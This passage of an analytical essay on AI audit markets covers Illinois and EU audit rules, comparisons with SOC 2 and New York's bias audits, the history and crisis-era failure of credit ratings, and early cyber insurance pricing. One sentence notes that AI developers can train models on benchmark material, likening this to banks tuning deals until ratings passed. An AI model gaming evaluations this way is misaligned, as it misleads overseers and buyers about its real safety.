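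Each developer also writes its own framework, which sets out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. One developer might require them when a model can help a beginner make a weapon, and another when it can help an expert. Both could pass audits against their own frameworks, and an insurer comparing the two reports would learn little about which developer was riskier.

The fine for not having the audit done is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just qualifies, that is at most 0.2% of revenue for the first violation and 0.6% for each later one. Koivula and Tlaie note that the $10 million to $50 million they want from each developer is in the same range as an average S&P 500 company's audit fees. If an Illinois audit cost a similar amount, paying the fine would be cheaper. Most developers will probably comply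 anyway, because being caught without an audit would be embarrassing and because both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law.

Finding an auditor may be harder than paying one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. In a newspaper column, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that no licence, register or disciplinary board exists for the job. They also think the law rules out the many evaluation groups that have research relationships with developers. That seems too strong, since the ban is on financial interests and a research partnership need not involve one. (Both columnists helped found an AI assurance company.)

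In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they follow the AI Act, must have outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the terms. Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security rules. They get access to materials including the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip the evaluation if it has already shown a similar model to be safe, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. While qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception could let developers skip many evaluations.

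| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Six signatories | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that sign |
| What the auditor assesses | Whether internal controls work | Compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and public reports | Systemic risk from the model |
| Who may do it | Not defined | Competent auditors with no financial interest in the developer | Independent evaluators with technical expertise |
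| Access | Not defined | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Deep access to the model |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Indirect, through the AI Act |
| Estimate of expected loss | No | No | No |

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, either to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which took effect on August 10, 2026, contains the detailed rules, including how the Commission selects independent experts. The draft rules provided for access to source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. Because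 the Commission picks the experts, they have less reason to please the developer. But these evaluations are investigations and will not create regular business for auditors.

Developers could comply with all of these rules without anyone agreeing on how to price model risk. The rules should produce more audits of frontier developers but do almost nothing to increase demand from the hospitals, banks and software firms that use their models.

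### Audits that sell without a loss estimate

Companies already buy many audits that put no figure on expected losses. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's controls over security and related matters are well designed and, usually, whether they worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO counted more than 70,000 valid certificates worldwide at the end of 2022. Neither kind of audit gives an insurer an estimate of how often hackers will succeed or how much they will steal.

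Software companies buy SOC 2 audits mainly because customers ask for them. If two business customers, each worth $30,000 a year in profit, refuse to renew without a SOC 2 report, the company stands to lose $60,000 a year in profit. A $30,000 audit is then worth buying even if no insurer ever reads it.

Demand for payment-card audits comes from card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which require merchants to follow a common security standard. The largest merchants need a formal assessment every year, while smaller ones can usually fill in a questionnaire. A merchant that refuses can face charges from its bank and eventually lose the ability to take cards. These assessments don't predict losses very well. Target passed one in September 2013, about two months before hackers began stealing the details of 40 million cards from its stores.

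AI audits mostly lack the shared criteria that SOC 2, ISO 27001 and payment-card audits have. A customer who asks for a SOC 2 report knows roughly what it will contain. AI buyers seldom have an equivalent report to request, which may matter more to them than the lack of a loss estimate. According to Desai, the American accountants' institute and AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting. This adds tests of AI agents to an audit that many companies already buy. If customers start asking for the combined audit, demand for AI audits could grow considerably without any change in insurance.

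Financial audits were already common in the US before the law required them. George Benston reported in *The Value of the SEC's Accounting Disclosure Requirements* (1969) that 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had outside auditors in 1926. Malackowski and Malackowski credit the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 with building a profession around the audit. Those laws did make audits compulsory for public companies, but they extended and standardised a practice that lenders and shareholders already found useful.

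A financial auditor doesn't estimate the chance that a company will fail, but the audit makes the company's profits and debts more believable, and investors already know how to use those numbers to value a share. Financial audits are therefore weaker evidence against the missing-measure explanation than SOC 2 reports are. An AI auditor could similarly confirm an error rate, but insurers don't yet know how to turn that rate into a price.

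Malackowski and Malackowski think measurement always comes first, followed by a profession and then a market. Their best example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where buyers had to inspect each wagonload until the Board of Trade set standard grades. After that, a receipt for a given grade meant the same thing to everyone. The grades helped, but people in that market already wanted to buy grain, whereas many companies that use AI do not yet want an audit.

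### New York's impact ratio

New York City has tried a common measure for one kind of AI risk. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor has to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. An impact ratio is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often:

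$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate for the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool picks 160 of the men and 90 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under an old rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool.

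Every auditor can calculate this ratio the same way, and anyone can compare the results, yet few employers publish one. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision. Employers largely judge this for themselves, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

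Nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8. Most tools may have had ratios that high, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 also had a strong reason to decide its tool was exempt. Publishing the figure could invite a discrimination lawsuit, while the city's fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the city department responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about such a tool, three quarters of their calls didn't reach the right place.

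Local Law 144 is good evidence that a common measure and a legal duty together can still fail to create much demand. It is weaker evidence about whether a common measure of *risk* would create demand, because the law's impact ratio doesn't estimate losses. If a tool with a ratio of 0.75 picked 90 women for interviews, it would have picked 30 more at the rate it picked men. An insurer would still need to know how many of those 30 would sue and what a court would award. The ratio was never linked to a premium, so an employer with an excellent ratio had nothing to gain from an insurer by publishing it.

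### Which demand needs a common measure

SOC 2, ISO 27001 and payment-card audits all sell widely without a common risk measure, so a thick audit market doesn't require one. A common measure probably wouldn't be sufficient either, although the New York case alone is not enough evidence to establish that. The clinic example gives another reason to doubt that it would be, because the supplier would turn down a worthwhile audit even if everyone measured the risk perfectly.

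Companies buy audits when they would otherwise lose something, such as a contract or the ability to accept card payments. The auditor needs only to show that the company meets agreed criteria, so business customers and regulators could create a great deal of demand for AI audits before anyone works out how to price model risk. It is therefore too strong to say that audit markets in general are thin because model risk has no common measure. For companies that use AI, the lack of customers or laws requiring an audit probably matters more. For frontier developers, the small number of possible audit buyers matters more, and six contracts under the White House accord will not give the market comparable prices.

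When demand for audits depends on insurers and investors, a common measure of risk is close to necessary, provided that the company bears enough of its own losses for the premium to matter. An insurer can reward a good audit using its own private method, but a company like the one behind system B saves far more when rival insurers can interpret the same result.

A customer's audit requirement also gives a company no reason to exceed it. Suppose business customers insist on an audit showing that a chatbot makes a costly error in fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations. System A, with 1 in 10,000, and System B, with 1 in 40,000, both pass. Both companies buy an audit, but the company that makes B gets nothing extra for its system's lower error rate, which is a quarter of A's.

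## Credit ratings as a common risk scale

For more than a century, investors have used credit ratings as a common measure of default risk. Each rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will fail to pay a debt in full and on time. A pension fund in Ohio and a bank in Osaka can therefore form roughly the same view of what a BBB bond should pay. AI audits have no such scale, so two insurers reading the same audit cannot form a similarly consistent view of how to price the risk.

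### From credit reports to bond grades

Credit ratings began as a way to judge shopkeepers. In the 1830s, a New York wholesaler sold cloth on credit to traders hundreds of miles away and had little idea which of them would pay. In 1841 the brothers Lewis and Arthur Tappan founded an agency to find out, according to Financial History (2015). Local correspondents sent reports on nearby firms to the head office, which edited and sold them. By that August the agency had 133 subscribers, mostly in the dry-goods trade, according to a book excerpt on the history website Bunk.

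These mercantile agencies sold opinions about other people's businesses, and some of those people sued them. Flandreau and Mesavage (2013) describe an Australian case over a report that R. G. Dun, a leading agency, sold in 1903. They compare it with a 2012 case in which another Australian court found against the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P). An AI auditor whose conclusions reach insurers and customers would face the same risk of being sued.

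John Moody applied the idea to bonds in 1909, grading mostly railroad debt in a printed volume that investors could buy. Poor's, Standard Statistics and Fitch had all followed by 1924, though historians disagree about some of the dates. The bond market was already large when Moody started, and investors needed help choosing bonds, so he didn't have to create demand for ratings.

Investors had used the grades for almost fifty years by the time the economist W. Braddock Hickman published *Corporate Bond Quality and Investor Experience* (1958), which compared them with defaults on American corporate bonds issued between 1900 and 1943, a period that includes the Great Depression. Measured by value, about 6% of the bonds in each of the top two grades defaulted, compared with 13% in the third grade, 19% in the fourth and 42% in the grades below that. The grades had ranked the bonds well by default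 risk, although the top two hardly differed.

### Default rates by grade

S&P now publishes this kind of comparison every year. The table gives default rates for companies worldwide from S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), which covers 1981 to 2024.

| Grade | Default within one year (average) | Default within one year (worst year) | Default within five years | Default within ten years |
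|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.65% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.38% | 0.39% | 1.03% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.99% | 1.36% | 2.86% |
| BB | 0.56% | 4.24% | 5.75% | 10.44% |
| B | 2.93% | 13.84% | 15.60% | 22.02% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 49.46% | 46.53% | 50.43% |

A lender can turn these numbers into a price. Suppose a bank lends $1 million for five years and expects to lose 60% of the money if the borrower defaults. The expected loss is about $8,200 for a BBB borrower and $34,500 for a BB borrower. To cover the difference, the bank must charge the BB borrower roughly $5,300 more a year, or about half a percentage point of interest. A company that moves up from BB to BBB can expect to save about that much, which gives it a reason to pay for a rating.

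Default rates vary widely around these averages. Only 0.25% of companies rated B defaulted in 2007, but 10.87% did in 2009. A forecast of 3% every year would have been right on average but far off in both of those years. In the strict sense of calibration, the grades are therefore poorly calibrated from one year to the next. S&P doesn't promise yearly calibration, and S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines AAA as an "extremely strong" capacity to meet financial commitments, without giving a default rate.

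S&P claims that its grades rank companies correctly by default risk. It measures this with a Gini ratio, which would be 100% if every company that defaulted had a lower grade than every company that survived, and zero if the grades were no better than chance. The ratio averages about 83% over one-year periods and 72% over five-year periods. In 2024, 97 of the 130 defaulters that had a rating at the start of the year were in the lowest category, CCC/C.

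Even the order of the top two ratings is uncertain. AAA companies defaulted slightly more often than AA companies over five years. The difference is probably not meaningful, because very few companies are rated AAA (S&P counted seven at the start of 2024).

### Why the scale worked

Everyone who uses a credit rating cares about the same event, default. A missed payment has a date, an amount and usually a public record, so an investor can check a grade without trusting the agency. KBRA's *Global Cumulative Default Rate Study* (2026) reports that over ten years, borrowers rated below investment grade (BB or lower) defaulted nearly 18 times as often as investment-grade borrowers. Anyone can compare KBRA's record with that of S&P, a larger rival, because both agencies count defaults.

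Default is less clear-cut than it looks, though. If a struggling company owes $100 million and persuades its lenders to accept new debt worth $70 million instead, S&P counts this as a default even though the company has missed no payment. Such "distressed exchanges" made up nearly 60% of the defaults in S&P's 2024 figures. The agencies also grade slightly different things. Moody's bases its grades on expected loss, while S&P and Fitch base theirs on the probability of default (Griffin and Tang, 2009, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*). If two bonds each have a 2% chance of default but investors would recover 80% on one and 40% on the other, the expected losses are 0.4% and 1.2%. Investors still treat Moody's Baa and S&P's BBB as equivalent, and the difference seldom matters much for ordinary company bonds, so a common scale evidently doesn't need perfect agreement about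 what it measures.

Long records helped, and so did bond prices. Many bonds trade often, and their yields (the return a buyer gets at the current price) reflect how risky investors think the borrower is. If a BBB bond yields as much as most BB bonds, investors probably think the grade is too high. Anyone who compares yields can therefore see that an agency might be wrong without waiting years for a default.

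### How regulators made ratings compulsory

American bank regulators began to rely on ratings during the Depression. From 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks value bonds rated BBB or better at what they had paid for them, but required them to write lower-rated bonds down to market prices. In 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in "recognized rating manuals". Financial History credits that rule with securing the rating agencies' position. State insurance regulators later adopted similar rules.

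These rules didn't settle whose ratings counted. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wanted to base brokers' capital requirements on ratings. To stop brokers from buying high ratings from a new agency willing to sell them, it created a category of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" and put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. The SEC admitted only four more firms over the next 25 years, and mergers brought the number back to three. The Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, by the economist Lawrence White, treats the scarcity of these designations as a barrier to entry. A new agency couldn't get the designation without customers, and it needed the designation to attract them.

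The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that rating agencies sell regulatory licences. Suppose a rule lets an insurer hold a bond only if an approved agency has rated it BBB or better. That rating is then valuable to the borrower even if every investor knows it contains no information. Partnoy's theory explains how agencies stayed so profitable after well-known mistakes, such as when the big agencies rated Enron investment grade until a few days before it went bankrupt in 2001.

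Investors bought ratings for more than twenty years before any rule required them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) studies the effects of Moody's first ratings, in 1909. Investors hadn't expected those ratings, and no regulation or investment mandate referred to them. Bond yields changed anyway, and differences in what investors knew about the bonds shrank. These effects are hard to explain unless the ratings contained information.

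This is good evidence about 1909, but it doesn't show how much of today's demand for ratings comes from information and how much from rules. Researchers can't easily separate the two, because a downgrade now affects which investors may hold a bond as well as what they think of it. The two views are also compatible, since ratings probably got into the rules because they were useful, and the rules then kept up demand whether or not the ratings stayed useful. White (2010) argues in *Markets* that once regulators had outsourced their judgments to three agencies, any serious mistake by those agencies was almost certain to do serious damage.

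### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

For their first sixty years, the agencies sold ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, they began charging the companies that issue bonds. Historians give several reasons for the change. Photocopiers made it easy to copy a rating manual instead of buying it. The collapse of the railroad company Penn Central in 1970 frightened investors and made borrowers more eager to prove they were financially sound. Borrowers also needed ratings to satisfy regulations.

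The issuer-pays model of credit ratings solved the public-goods problem that still holds back a common measure of AI risk. A borrower is willing to pay for a rating because it gets a cheaper loan, and every investor can then use the rating for free.

But charging borrowers also gives the agency a reason to please them. In evidence to the Senate, White (2009) called the potential conflicts obvious, and noted that three smaller American agencies still charged investors. Investors can have a stake in the rating too, since a fund that already owns a bond doesn't want it downgraded. For about three decades the conflict with borrowers seemed manageable, because an agency had thousands of corporate customers, none of which mattered much on its own, and a reputation for leniency would have cost it more than any single fee.

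Mortgage-backed debt was different. A handful of large banks arranged most of the deals, and the fees were high, so an agency that annoyed one bank could lose a noticeable part of its income.

### How the mortgage ratings failed

A mortgage-backed security pools thousands of home loans and pays investors from the borrowers' payments. The bank that arranges it divides it into layers called tranches. The bottom tranche loses money first, and the top tranche loses money only after the ones below it have lost everything. A pool of mediocre loans can therefore support a large AAA tranche, as long as not too many of the loans fail together.

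To grade the top tranche, an agency had to estimate how likely the tranche was to lose money, and it had little data. Lenders had made few subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit) before the 1990s. American house prices had risen in most years since then, so the records showed how these borrowers behaved when they could sell or refinance a house worth more than the loan. Nobody had comparable records of what they did when prices fell nationwide.

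Average default rates mattered less than correlation. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if at least 16 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000, and a AAA rating looks right. Now suppose house prices have a 1-in-10 chance of falling, and each loan has a 23% chance of default if they fall and a 3% chance if they don't. The average chance of default is still 5%, but the top tranche now has nearly a 1-in-10 chance of losing money. An agency could have estimated the average perfectly and still have underestimated the tranche's chance of loss by a factor of more than two thousand.

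Lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks repeated the process by buying them, pooling them and dividing the pool into new tranches. The result was called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, CDOs transformed the mortgage market by creating new demand for the lower tranches.

The same mistake is much more expensive in a CDO. Suppose a CDO contains 100 lower tranches from different pools, each with a 1-in-10 chance of failing, and its top tranche loses money only if more than 30 of them fail. If failures are independent, the chance of that is less than one in 100 million. If all 100 fail together when house prices fall, the chance is one in ten. The second round of pooling then adds almost no safety, because the same event ruins every tranche.

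Banks could also shop for ratings. Griffin and Tang explain that a bank arranging CDOs had free access to the agencies' software, so it usually knew the model's result before asking for a rating. It could change the deal until the model gave the result it wanted. If the agency still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency.

Ratings shopping inflates grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies judge that 70%, 75% and 80% of the same $1 billion deal deserves AAA. The bank hires the third agency and sells $50 million more AAA debt than the average opinion of 75% supports. The next bank does the same, and investors see only the most favorable opinion on each deal.

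Finally, bank rules rewarded high grades. Under American capital rules from 2002, a bank with $100 million of ordinary home loans needed at least $4 million of its own capital to absorb losses. The same amount of AAA mortgage tranches required $1.6 million, and BBB tranches required $8 million. A bank could use the AAA grade to hold less capital without believing the grade was accurate, as Partnoy's theory would predict.

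Mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. In 2006, Moody's gave its top grade to 9,029 mortgage securities, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010). The Commission found in its final report that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade that year.

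Rating agencies corrected their ratings in bursts. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007, 500 of them by more than ten steps on a scale of about twenty. Over 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of which had been AAA, according to the published version of their paper. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs, as a Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

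Many investors could hold only highly rated debt, so the mass downgrades forced them to sell at the same time. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate panel called the downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis". That may understate the responsibility of others, since the borrowers would have defaulted whatever grade the debt had. But so many institutions relied on the same grades that correcting them caused a separate shock.

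### Was it error or leniency?

Thin data and a bad estimate of correlation could explain the failure even if the agencies had followed their own rules. To test whether they had, Griffin and Tang collected data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the AAA share that the agency's own model supported with the share it approved.

On average, the agency approved an AAA share 12.1 percentage points larger than its model supported. In a $500 million deal, that is about $60 million of extra AAA debt. The agency adjusted upwards in 84% of cases. The pattern was not explained by an experienced manager or extra insurance, either of which might have justified a larger share. Low scores explained much of it. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest scores, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest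 scores, the agency made almost no adjustment.

CDOs with large adjustments had more downgrades than the others, which suggests that the adjustments did not reflect good judgment. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007 more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only the agency's default standard for AA. They estimate that the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB if the agency had followed its model and its standards. These figures come from a 2009 draft, and the version published in 2012 reports the same pattern of adjustments and downgrades.

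This is strong evidence that the agency departed from its own measure in a direction that suited its customers, but it covers only one agency and doesn't show what the analysts were thinking. Former Moody's analysts blamed the pursuit of market share. Richard Michalek, another former employee, told the Senate that the failures were unsurprising given the incentives that competent people faced (*Statement of Richard Michalek*). The model itself was also too optimistic about house prices, so many AAA tranches would have failed even if the agency had followed it exactly.

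The evidence on ratings shopping is weaker. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that agencies downgraded CDO tranches more often, and more severely, when only one agency had rated them. This is consistent with banks settling for the one agency that would give them the grade they wanted. Benmelech and Dlugosz call the evidence only suggestive, because deals with one rating might differ from others in other ways.

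Competition between rating agencies may make ratings less informative. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P in corporate ratings by comparing industries and years in which Fitch had a larger or smaller market share. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher grades, and those grades matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less accurately.

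That result is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) repeated the analysis, controlled for unobserved differences between industries, and found no such effect. Evidence on government debt is also mixed. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, Alsakka finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Competition probably doesn't reliably make grades worse. But these studies give little support to the hope, encouraged by Lizzeri's theory of certifiers, that competition will make grades better while the party being graded chooses the grader.

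Company ratings held up fairly well in the crisis even though issuers pay for those too, so the issuer-pays model can't be the whole explanation. The model did the most harm where records were short, customers were few and the product could be designed around the test. S&P Global reports a five-year default rate of 0.34% for AAA companies and 3.49% for AAA structured debt, such as mortgage tranches. The structured debt rate is also higher than the rate for BBB companies.

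### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, America's main legal response to the crisis, required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness. White had recommended a similar change, in which banks would still have to hold safe bonds but would have to justify to regulators themselves that the bonds were safe. They could use any adviser they liked, which would open the market to new methods and firms.

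Federal regulators did most of this over the next few years. A national bank that buys a bond now has to judge for itself whether the issuer can pay, but a small bank with no credit analysts probably still starts with the rating.

Regulators and investors still rely on credit ratings. When the Federal Reserve set up a programme to buy company bonds in the 2020 pandemic, its rules referred explicitly to ratings from the major recognised agencies, as the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out. The Fed needed to decide quickly which of thousands of companies qualified, and had no other measure that everyone would accept. Dodd-Frank doesn't bind the states, whose insurance regulators use ratings to help set capital requirements, or private investors, who write minimum ratings into fund mandates and loan contracts. Bank rules in many other countries also cite ratings.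 The three largest agencies still account for more than 90% of outstanding ratings in the United States.

Problems with structured debt have persisted too. Griffin (2020) looked at collateralized loan obligations, which resemble CDOs but contain loans to companies, and found that 8% of AAA tranches didn't meet S&P's own modelling criteria at the time. (Griffin owns consulting firms that work on such questions.) None of those tranches defaulted during the pandemic. The criteria may have been stricter than necessary, or the government's rescue of the economy may have prevented defaults.

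### What carries over to AI

AI has no single outcome comparable to default in credit. A chatbot may promise a refund, leak medical records, repeat copyrighted text or give dangerous advice, and these events differ in cost, in who is harmed and in whether anyone notices. A single letter grade for "AI risk" would have to weigh them all, and a hospital and a bookshop would want different weights. A grade for a narrower outcome, such as paid claims over false statements by customer-service chatbots, looks more feasible. Rating agencies had to decide that a distressed exchange counts as a default, and insurers could similarly agree on what counts as a claim.

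For frequent, small losses, an AI scale might be easier to check than a credit scale. At the start of 2024, S&P rated 1,399 companies A and 1,848 BBB. At the average default rates, fewer than one company in the A group and between two and three in the BBB group would default each year, so it takes many years of data to show that A is safer. A year's claims from ten chatbots like system A and ten like system B would be enough to tell the two kinds apart. This works only if insurers share their claims records, and it doesn't work for rare disasters, for which no realistic amount of data would be enough.

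Records would also go out of date much faster. On average, 87% of companies rated BBB still have that grade a year later. A company changes its debts and business fairly slowly, and publishes accounts. An AI supplier can replace the model behind a product overnight, so a grade would have to lapse after such changes, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. A thirty-year record of grades for systems that each lasted six months could still be useful, but only if the grading method kept working as the technology changed. The mortgage ratings did not meet that condition, because methods that had worked for company debt worked poorly for a new product.

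There is also no market price to check an AI grade against, because nobody trades the liability for, say, a customer-service chatbot. Insurance quotes are the nearest substitute, but they are private, usually change once a year and include the insurer's own guesses about how many policyholders might claim at once. A BBB bond that yields as much as a BB bond can suggest that its rating is too lenient. If an AI grader became too lenient, there would be no similar signal, and the first warning might be insurance claims.

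In several ways the AI market resembles the mortgage market more than the corporate bond market. Its records are short and come mostly from a period without a major disaster. Many products depend on a few models, as many mortgage tranches depended on house prices. Developers can also train models on benchmark material, much as banks could run a deal through the rating agencies' software and adjust it until it passed. An agency that graded AI products one at a time, for a fee from the supplier, would recreate most of the conditions under which AAA ratings became unreliable.

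Some of those conditions are a matter of choice. The grader could publish loss rates by grade every year, as S&P does for defaults, and report new kinds of product separately instead of using one set of letters for everything. It could also publish every departure from its model, a practice that would have exposed the adjustments Griffin and Tang had to reconstruct. Someone other than the supplier could choose the grader, which would make it harder to shop for a favorable grade.

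It also matters whether grades are tested before they are required. Investors used bond ratings voluntarily for 22 years before American bank regulators relied on them, and during that time an agency with useless grades would have struggled to sell its manuals. If a law or a standard insurance contract required an AI grade before anyone had compared grades with losses, suppliers would buy it at once and the audit market would no longer be thin. But a grader could stay in business for years without showing that systems it graded A were safer than those it graded B.

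## Cyber insurance without a settled risk measure

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, data breaches and similar computer trouble, has sold even though insurers still have no settled way to measure a customer's risk. They started without anything like the letter grades bond investors use, or the long record of defaults those grades can be checked against. Premiums worldwide passed $16 billion in 2025, according to Munich Re estimates in Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

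### Early prices

In 1997 Steve Haase led the creation of one of the first cyber policies, which the insurer AIG underwrote. Haase had hardly any loss data. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, and a company with a certificate from the National Computer Security Association paid 25% less, according to getAbstract's summary of Josephine Wolff's book *Cyberinsurance Policy*.

Cyber insurance therefore began with the kind of discount that AI auditors would like insurers to offer. AIG can't have known that certified companies had 25% fewer losses, so the discount must have been largely a guess. At the lowest premium, the discount saved $625 a year, which wouldn't have paid for much of an audit.

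US cyber insurance premiums were still below $1 billion in 2012. Insurers in the regulated part of the American market must file their policies, application forms and pricing formulas with state officials, so outsiders can see how they set prices. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, studied 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017.

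In 56 of the filings, the insurer explained where its prices came from. One insurer estimated the frequency of attacks from a 2011 crime survey and another industry survey, and some of the costs from a 2003 article in a business review. Another had received no claims in three years. A third used ten years of loss trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which is unrelated to hacking and covers people accused of mismanaging things like pension plans.

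Many insurers set prices by looking at what their competitors charged. In slides for the US Federal Trade Commission, Romanosky and colleagues paraphrased one insurer's explanation as "We're using someone else's guess." People in the industry told them that this practice was common and appropriate, and a new insurer may have no better starting point. But if most insurers copy one another, similar prices are not evidence that the prices are right.

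### From a questionnaire to a premium

Of the 69 pricing formulas in the filings, 19 charged a flat rate, so a careful business paid the same as a careless one. The slides give an example for a small business. The insurer assumed a 0.20% chance of a computer attack each year and an average cost of $49,800, which makes the expected loss $99.60. It wanted to keep 35% of the premium for expenses and profit, so it divided $99.60 by 0.65 and charged $153.

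The other 50 formulas multiplied a base rate for the customer's size by other factors. In one sample table, the base rate is $5,000 for a company with up to $100 million in assets and $45,000 for one with about a thousand times as much. Raising the coverage limit from $1 million to $10 million multiplies the price by about 4.8.

Take a hospital with $200 million in assets that wants $5 million of cover. Its base rate is $7,000. The factor for the limit is 2.987 and the factor for healthcare is 1.20, which brings the premium to about $25,100. The insurer then asks whether the hospital has a written security policy and reviews it every year. Two yeses can cut the premium to $20,100, and two noes can raise it to $30,100. (The sample tables may come from different insurers, and a real formula had more factors.)

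Insurers were already rewarding security, or at least documentation of it. In 39 of the 69 formulas, answers to security questions affected the price. But the insurers could hardly have known whether a hospital with a written policy had a third fewer losses than one without. The underwriter could also set the discount anywhere from 10% to 20%.

Romanosky and colleagues also found 34 different questionnaires, with a median of 26 questions. Most insurers asked what sensitive data a company held, how many records it had and whether it followed the payment-card standard. They asked little about the company's computers, and usually asked whether a policy existed rather than what was in it. Only one questionnaire mentioned an ISO standard, and only one had a question about security spending.

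Insurers barely considered audits when setting these prices. One Californian insurer asked whether the customer had reviewed its computing supplier's latest SAS 70 report, a forerunner of today's SOC 2. The answer was yes or no, so an excellent report and a mediocre one had the same effect on the premium.

### Ransomware and required controls

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them, surged around 2020. Fitch put the loss ratio on standalone US cyber policies at about 73% in 2020, up from an average of about 42% over the previous five years. It was still about 65% in 2021. An insurer that spends 30% of its premiums on commissions, staff and other costs loses money once its loss ratio passes 70%.

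Much of insurers' questioning had focused on stolen data, but ransomware can hurt a company that has little data worth stealing. A factory with few customer records would have looked cheap to insure, but stopping its machines for a week could cost millions. Insurers had also disagreed about whether to cover ransom. Romanosky and colleagues found that almost half of the policies they read excluded claims related to extortion or ransom, while about a third covered them.

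By Marsh's index, US cyber insurance prices were 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, enough to raise the hospital's $25,100 premium to about $57,700. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) reports that US premiums, excluding the less regulated surplus lines market, more than doubled between 2019 and 2021 to $4.6 billion. Much of that increase came from higher prices, so it doesn't mean that companies had twice as much cover.

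Insurers also began to insist on particular controls. The best known is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which makes users prove their identity in a second way, such as with a code from a phone. Many insurers also wanted offline backups and software that monitors staff computers for signs of an attack. A company without these controls could find it hard to get cover at any price.

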